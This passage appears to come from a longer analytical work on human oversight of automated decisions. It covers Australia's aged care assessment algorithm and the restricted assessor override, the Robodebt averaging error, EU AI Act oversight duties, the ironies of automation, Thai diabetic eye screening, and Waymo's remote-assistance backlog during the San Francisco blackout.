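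While preparing the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to end the override. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override* reports that early guidance had promised assessors an override. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials later acknowledged consulting no one on the final algorithm. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department planned to publish a new manual and phone the assessment organisations to explain the limits.

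The override button remains in the software, but assessors may use it only to recommend a short-term programme or residential care. An assessor who thinks level 5 is too low can recommend a care home but not level 6. Staff thus have more discretion to recommend moving someone into care than to recommend more support at home.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that too often speed up people's decline. The others include long waits, co-payments and rising prices, so the submission cannot show how much harm the tool does by itself.

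Assessors can still correct the answers they enter, so an assessor who cannot change an unsuitable result may be tempted to change the answers instead, for instance by recording that someone cannot wash alone when they can do it slowly. The department uses past assessments to refine the algorithm, and those would then include false answers. An override with a written reason would leave the answers intact and show the department where staff disagreed with the algorithm. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged an outcome, officials could not tell them.

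### What reviews can show

Older people have 28 days after receiving a decision to ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. That is roughly ten times as many a month.

The department had finalised 606 of the review requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. The 132 changed decisions were 59% of those the department affirmed or changed, but only 22% of all finalised requests. Earlier in the year, officials had reported 24 changed decisions among 181 finalised reviews, or 13%.

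These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think they have received too little and almost never when they think they have received too much. They also have to know they have a right to a review and request it within four weeks. Someone with dementia and no family nearby may do neither, even if the tool has badly underestimated their needs.

Suppose the tool makes 100,000 decisions and sets 5% of them too low. If 3% of the people affected ask for a review, along with 0.1% of everyone else, the department receives 245 requests and finds an error in 150 of them, or 61%. Suppose instead that the tool sets 20% of decisions too low, but only 0.75% of those affected ask for a review. The department again finds about 150 errors, so the review results look much the same even though the tool makes four times as many errors.

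The criteria in the Aged Care Rules allow no ongoing level other than the one the algorithm produces. A reviewer bound by those criteria could correct a wrong answer from the interview, but could not change a rule that gave a correct answer too little weight. Some of the 132 changes may therefore reflect mistakes by assessors, and some of the 92 affirmed decisions may have applied the algorithm correctly to a person it does not suit.

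The tool's handling of motor neurone disease is clearer evidence that it lacked a relevant fact. The disease can destroy a person's ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years, so someone who can still walk today may soon need constant care. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) complains about how the tool treats people with the disease. On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for them, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were.

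The diagnosis resembles Meehl's broken leg, since a doctor can confirm it and everyone roughly agrees on what it means. Adding it to the rules is better than relying on each assessor to notice the problem and override the tool, because the rule also protects people whose assessor has never seen the disease. But a rule for the next condition has to wait until somebody notices that the tool handles it badly, and people with rare conditions may make too few complaints for anyone to see a pattern.

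Dementia is harder to cover with one rule, because people with the same diagnosis need very different amounts of help. Dementia Australia's *Senate Inquiry into the Support at Home* (2026) calls for assessments that better capture cognitive needs. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners wants the programme to recognise a diagnosis by a person's own doctor, according to The Medical Republic's *Support at Home program rife with 'unnecessary additional assessments'*. A family doctor who has known a patient for 20 years may have noticed a decline that a single interview would miss, and the tool could collect that information without giving the doctor control of the budget.

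Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises the broader objection that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and the errors compound. If each test were wrong for 5% of people and the errors were independent, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong score, compared with 14% for three tests. But many wrong scores would not change the final level, so these figures exaggerate the problem. The article's stronger point is that no study has measured how well the combined assessment predicts the services people end up needing.

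### Two inquiries

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the office at first examined complaints but not the algorithm itself, and that critics thought this distinction absurd.

The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results. It had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier welfare scheme. The first was that agencies publish the rules behind their automated decisions, explain them in plain language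 and give people a way to challenge a result. The second was that a dedicated body check how such decisions were working.

The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, because experts can inspect written rules and regression equations far more easily than a large neural network, but only if the department publishes them. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this information to reproduce people's results.

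The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right or count how many people had received a wrong one. A department can run an accurate system unreasonably, for instance by refusing to explain it, so the report is good evidence about how the department ran the tool but weak evidence about the tool's accuracy. The report does weaken the department's main assurance, which cited the 22,000 pilot assessments and the 200,000 later ones. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

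A Senate committee went further in an interim report in November. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays and forcing people into hospitals or care homes too early. The committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. Like the reviews, a parliamentary inquiry hears mainly from people with a reason to come forward. Their evidence can show that serious failures happen, but not how common they are or whether the old system caused fewer.

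Yesil also points out that an override would not fix the scoring. If the algorithm undervalues memory loss, an override helps only the people whose assessors notice and object, while others with memory loss still get too little.

### The department's case for consistency

The old system relied heavily on discretion, and the department argues that people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved between 20% and 25% of home-care packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. The department also says some people received more than they needed, and cites $4 billion in package funds that had accumulated unspent.

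These figures are suggestive but not conclusive. Some places may have had frailer applicants, and some of the money may have gone unspent because nobody was available to provide the care. Still, the concern is reasonable, since valuations in the Dakar property trial also depended heavily on which official visited. An older person's care should not depend on getting a generous assessor. Discretion may also favour people who describe their needs confidently over those who are ashamed to admit them.

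Funding is also limited. An assessor in someone's living room can see how much a higher budget would help that person, but not who is still waiting for one. Overrides would therefore tend to raise budgets. If delegates moved 20,000 people a year from level 4 to level 5, at about $10,000 each, it would cost $200 million a year, enough to fund about 6,700 people at level 4.

The department's argument is incomplete because consistent decisions can all be wrong in the same way. For people with a given kind of need:

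average squared error = (average error)² + variance

Variance here measures how much the decisions differ from one another. Suppose someone needs $40,000 of care a year. One assessor would approve $34,000 and another $46,000, so their average error is zero but each is wrong by $6,000. The algorithm approves $32,000 every time, so its decisions don't vary, but it is wrong by $8,000, more than either assessor. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the average squared error is 36 for the assessors and 64 for the algorithm.

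If the two assessors had approved $25,000 and $55,000, their average squared error would have been 225 and the algorithm would have been much better. The algorithm could also do better for the many people with ordinary mobility problems but worse for the few with a fast-moving disease. In that case, the government should restrict assessors' discretion only for the first group. The department cannot identify these groups from its figures on regional differences, which measure how much decisions varied but not how far they were from the right answer.

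The government could allow overrides without going back to the old system. It could limit them to listed grounds that somebody else can check, such as a diagnosis or a carer's sudden death, and publish how often each organisation uses them. It could also reserve a fixed sum for them, so that granting more overrides in one region did not lengthen the queue in another. These rules would address most of the department's objections.

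### Sending exceptional cases to head office

The government has chosen a narrower solution. In July 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said some people's circumstances did not fit neatly into a framework. If an assessment organisation believes the tool has not catered for someone's needs, it will be able to refer the case to the "system governor", who is the head of the department, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). The government expects referrals to start in January 2027.

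Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the change and said it would cover both funding and priority where a result was clearly incorrect. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the system, called it sensible but wanted clearer rights of appeal and a role for independent advocates. It also wanted the changes to allow for needs that shift after the assessment.

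This route has an advantage over giving every delegate an override, because a single team that handles all the exceptions can treat similar cases alike and watch the cost. The team can also notice that 40 referrals concern the same disease and have the rule changed.

But a referral passes the decision to somebody even further from the person's home. The assessor who saw the burnt pans has to describe them well enough to persuade an official who did not, so knowledge that is hard to write down may be lost. A referral also takes time, which is dangerous for someone whose condition is getting worse. The government could reduce this danger by letting the assessor's recommendation take effect provisionally until the department decides. If the department took 30 days and then refused, a provisional rise from level 4 to level 5 would have cost about $820.

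The Senate preferred a full override. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change a result they considered clinically wrong. Decision letters would have to state what part the tool had played, and anyone assessed since November 2025 who thought the algorithm had made a mistake could demand a new assessment. The Senate passed the bill in July (Australian Greens, *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool*, 2026), but in November the committee was still asking for a change in the law.

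### How Robodebt turned annual income into false debts

Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt, a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Robodebt used no machine learning. It checked the income that people had reported to the welfare agency against the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency calculated benefits by the fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. When people did not supply better figures, the scheme divided that total by 26 and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

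The table shows an invented case with simplified benefit rules. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $150 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wage | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit he correctly received | None | $500 |
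| Wage after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | Not claimed | $75 |

His wages for the year come to $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, he should have lost $425 of his benefit each fortnight. The scheme would therefore calculate an overpayment of 13 × $425, or $5,525, although he reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging income works when somebody earns about the same all year. The government applied it to people who claimed unemployment benefits, whose earnings were especially likely to vary because many had just lost a job or worked irregular shifts.

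Payslips usually recorded the missing fact. Before Robodebt, compliance officers often asked employers for them. The scheme moved that work to the people accused of owing money, some of whom had to find payslips several years old. If they did not reply, the scheme used the average, so a person who had moved house and never received the letter could end up with a debt.

Frontline staff objected at the time. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to warn the head of her department that the scheme was producing false debts. She could see the problem because her work had involved checking individual records. Her warning did not stop the scheme. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. By then it had wrongly claimed about $1.7 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

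In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the scheme's early automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*). It also blamed poor design and the suppression of concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme, and outside oversight of this kind is a weak safeguard if officials hide what their staff know.

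The aged care tool differs from Robodebt in ways that favour the tool. A trained person collects the facts, usually face to face, and legislation authorises the calculation. Payslips can also show whether a debt is false, whereas experts may honestly disagree about whether someone needs level 5 or level 6. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, still compares the two because clinical assessors cannot act on their disagreements with the algorithm. The comparison is fair on that point, but it does not show that the tool is wrong as often as Robodebt was.

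### Why a legal right to override is not enough

Another Australian welfare system shows that software may stay the same even after a law requires human judgement. In 2022 Parliament changed the rules for job seekers who missed their obligations, so that officials had to consider individual circumstances before cancelling a payment. The responsible agencies did not update their computer systems. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the systems cancelled the payments of 9,642 people without officials considering their circumstances, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

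The most detailed legal duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to Australia's own services. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

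Under the Act, AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits counts as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Simpler software may be exempt from these duties, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly have been excluded, and the first two layers of the Australian tool might be too, though lawyers could argue about whether the regression equations in the third layer qualify. Losing a benefit to a faulty calculation is just as harmful when the calculation is simple, so a government that wants to protect people from decisions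 made without relevant facts should base the duty on how the decision affects them, not on how the software works.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. The rules on automated decisions can therefore apply even when a person nominally makes the final decision.

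Even a well-drafted right can go unused. The Polish employment counsellors described earlier hardly ever used theirs, partly because they lacked time and feared their superiors. Many Australian assessors, by contrast, have the time and the facts but lack the authority. Changing the law would give them that authority but might also create some of the pressures the Polish counsellors faced.

In December 2024 the department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments. In notes from October 2025, it said it would monitor how often staff use the override and address inappropriate use through contract management, though with a "supportive and educational approach". That is a reasonable way to enforce the current limits. If Parliament restored the override and the department still treated each use as a possible problem, organisations that wanted to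 renew their contracts would have a reason to discourage staff from using it. The department would need to investigate unusually low rates of use as well as high ones.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* says that older people need transparency and review as well as human oversight. Transparency also helps staff override the algorithm correctly. An assessor who can see what the algorithm counted will not add money again for a fall it already included, and will know what to add if it left out a carer's illness.

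Similar questions may soon arise in disability support. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the national insurance scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that turn an assessment into a budget. The government has also announced an independent review of how the aged care tool sets funding and priority, due to be published in the first half of 2027.

That review could test the claims of both sides. Two experienced assessors could separately visit several hundred people chosen at random, without seeing the tool's result, and record the level of care each would choose and why. The differences between the two would measure the inconsistency that worries the department. The average gap between the tool's result and their joint judgement would show whether the tool gives some groups too little care. The reviewers could then show each assessor the tool's result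 and ask whether they would override it. A follow-up six months later could check which choice had better matched the care each person turned out to need.

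## What happens when a system hands control back

When the Australian aged care tool produces a result, the assessor may have just spent three hours with the older person, so they would already know the case if Parliament restored the power to override it. In many other services, the person who takes over has been doing other work or watching a system that seldom needed help, and must first find out what is happening.

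*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to step in when something goes wrong but is by then out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few steps. One who has only been monitoring may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

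Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, because people build that knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would not have those skills.

Automation can also make people look less skilled than they are. Suppose a caseworker gets 90% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right, and 80% of cases are easy. Their overall accuracy is 86%. If a system takes over the easy cases, the caseworker's accuracy falls to 70%, although they are as good as before. A manager might respond by automating the hard cases as well, without checking whether the system would do any better on them.

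Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. In the district of 1,000 fields, letting people decide 20 ordinary fields for practice, when the system could have handled them, would mean about three fewer good planting dates. Bainbridge adds that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get so little experience on the job. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

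### How long people need to take over

Most experiments on takeover times use driving simulators. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average. They took longer if they had been using a handheld device, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

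Some drivers take far longer than average to resume control. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers with no reason to hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers who have resumed control may also not steer steadily right away. In a 2014 experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Benefits officers taking over a claim, like drivers taking over a car, probably need time between responding and being ready to decide, but these figures don't directly measure how long officers need. A driver's delay comes mostly from looking up, understanding the road and moving, while an officer has to read a file and perhaps phone someone. Bainbridge notes that plant operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer can open a file within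 seconds but need an hour to understand it, so a service that measures only how quickly staff respond will underestimate the time they need.

For slower decisions, designers can work backwards from the deadline:

latest time to hand over = deadline − time to reach the person − time to collect facts − time to decide and act

Suppose a farmer must sow by Thursday evening. The farmer checks messages once a day, needs half a day to dig a hole and look at the soil, and another day to book a planter and sow. The service has to send the farmer the case by Tuesday morning. If it waits until Wednesday night, the farmer formally has the decision but can only accept the service's date or miss the deadline.

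### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment, and an ophthalmologist reviewed the photographs later. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics trying out a machine-learning system from Google. The system could grade the photographs while the patient was still there.

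The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. The study's rules then required the patient to see an ophthalmologist, even if the nurse had looked at the picture and seen no problem. Some patients had to travel to another site and miss work for an appointment they may not have needed.

Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is sensible, since a wrong "healthy" result could lead to someone losing their sight. But when the system abstained, nobody at the clinic gained the authority to decide, so the nurse's opinion had no effect. Abstaining also moved work to specialists who had little time for it. Thailand then had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. If the country had met its screening goal and referred a fifth of those screened because of poor photographs, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra patients a year, or about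 11 every working day.

Letting nurses clear these patients themselves would have carried its own risk, because Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs. Letting nurses ask a specialist to look at the rejected photograph before the patient travelled would have been safer. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a similar change the researchers made, in which eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records instead of seeing every such patient.

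The share of rejected photographs also depends on working conditions. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand and mentions poor lighting and weak internet connections. A health service that planned its staffing for 8% could receive nearly five times as many referrals as it expected.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Its driving software uses machine learning, but the failure that evening involved a procedure people had written for it.

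The self-driving cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. This reverses the usual positions, since the car is at the junction and the person is far away. The car is also requesting confirmation rather than deferring, since it drives itself once it has the answer. But a farm service that sent its agronomists thousands of questions in one afternoon would face the same wait for answers.

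Most of the facts come from two filings to California's utilities regulator. One is from the company, Waymo (2026). SFMTA filed the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, without notable trouble for the cars | Waymo |
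| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall of its cars | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

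Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. The company did not say how long the stops lasted, which matters more to an ambulance crew than the number of stops.

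The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because staff were too busy with the emergency to report every incident. It also accepts that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four such incidents.

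The company's phone line for emergency services was overloaded at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, probably mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The scale of the power cut doesn't fully excuse the company, since dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on the same line over five calls one afternoon in June without getting an effective response.

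Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Staffing may not have been the only bottleneck. A spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* partly blamed the power cut's effect on local connectivity, and extra staff would not help with requests that failed to reach them.

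Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre. A prompt answer to the second car in a line does not help until the first one moves. Remote staff who handle each request separately may therefore clear the street more slowly than someone who can see the whole junction.

### How fast a backlog grows

Suppose a relief agency's damage-mapping system refers doubtful cases to ten reviewers, who can each handle six an hour, or 60 in total. On a normal day, 40 cases arrive each hour. If they arrive at random and review times vary as textbook queueing models assume, the average wait is about half a minute, so a manager looking at these figures would see no reason to hire more reviewers.

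A storm then raises referrals to 200 an hour. The backlog after t hours is:

backlog = (200 − 60) × t

| Hours into the storm | Cases waiting | Wait for a case that arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 280 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 4 | 560 | 9 hours 20 minutes |

If referrals return to normal after four hours, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 20 cases an hour, because 40 new ones keep arriving. They need another 28 hours to clear it, working day and night. In general:

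time to clear = length of surge × (surge rate − capacity) / (capacity − normal rate)

A similar lag occurred in San Francisco, where reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not free the cars already stuck.

Extra reviewers slow the growth of the backlog and clear it faster afterwards. With 20 reviewers, 320 cases would be waiting at the end of the storm, and clearing them would take four hours instead of 28. Reviewing cases as fast as they arrived during the storm would take 34 reviewers, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

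The agency can also change what the reviewers do. If 20 of the 200 cases each hour are urgent and the system can recognise them, reviewers can easily keep up with those by taking them first. If the 160 extra cases an hour all come from one flooded valley, a reviewer could settle their common question once and apply the answer to the whole group. A wrong answer would then affect all of them, so somebody should check a few individually.

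The estimate of six cases an hour may be too high. If the agency measured it when reviewers still saw easy cases, and the system now sends them only hard ones, reviewers might manage only four each. Capacity would then be 40 an hour, the same as the normal load, and a backlog from a storm would never clear.

### What a working handover needs

A handover needs a particular person with the power to settle the case. In Thailand, the clinic had no such person. In San Francisco, firefighters ended up moving cars, and city officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on emergency crews for this, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. The railways' automatic return to full track inspection works better because it gives the work to inspectors who already know the line. The planned Australian review route, by contrast, sends cases to officials who have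 not met the older person. These are observed cases, and nobody has run a trial comparing handovers with and without a named recipient.

The power also has to work in practice. In April 2026 California adopted rules that require driverless car companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, and give crews access to a manual override. Some of the rules take effect later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), so the events of 4 July are not a fair test of them. Waymo cars were again caught in gridlock that day, during San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor said the manual overrides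 reportedly "did not work as designed". An agency should test its override in drills with the people who will use it.

The person taking over also needs enough time. The driving experiments support this for decisions that take seconds, and Bainbridge's work on plant operators supports it for decisions that take minutes. For decisions that take days, the only support is an argument, but it is fairly safe because people can't use facts they haven't had time to collect.

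People probably also need to know why they have received a case, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the Serengeti experiment, people were more accurate when a note told them that the model had deferred, and participants in the demand experiment did better once they knew which facts the algorithm used. Neither experiment tested a stated reason such as "the satellite and the soil probe disagree". With that reason, a farmer would at least know where to dig. Reasons could also help people spot patterns, since a worker who sees that a request is one of 200 from the same district in ten minutes will suspect a power cut.

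If nobody answers, the system needs a safe default. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. Waymo's cars waited by default, which was reasonable for one car at a quiet junction but not safe for a car in front of an ambulance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that several companies often design their cars to pull over if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. Pulling over is better than waiting if there is space to do it.

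The right default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A benefits agency could keep paying until someone reviews the case, because it can recover an overpayment later, while a family without money for food cannot wait. A planting service could delay sowing by a day or two, but not so long that the farmer misses the season. Apart from the evidence on stalled cars, the support for this requirement is mainly argument.

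A person's answer can also be worse than the default. The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Companies had told the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The person answering needs a good enough view of the scene, and should be able to reply "I can't tell" and leave the default in place.

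The arithmetic above and the events in San Francisco together support keeping spare capacity. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. That might be plenty on a normal day, but outsiders cannot tell how large a surge those workers could handle, because all seven companies that the senator's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. A farm or welfare service could likewise state in advance how many referrals an hour it can handle and what it will do when it receives more.

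Finally, the answers should lead to changes in the system, or people will have to keep giving the same ones. Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, and the 7,000 successful crossings do not show how often a car would have been wrong without confirmation. No before-and-after comparison has been published for either Waymo's change or the one in Thailand, so the benefit of such corrections is still unproven. A service could measure it by storing each answer with the reason for the referral, then checking whether the same question comes back less often the following season and whether errors in those cases rise.
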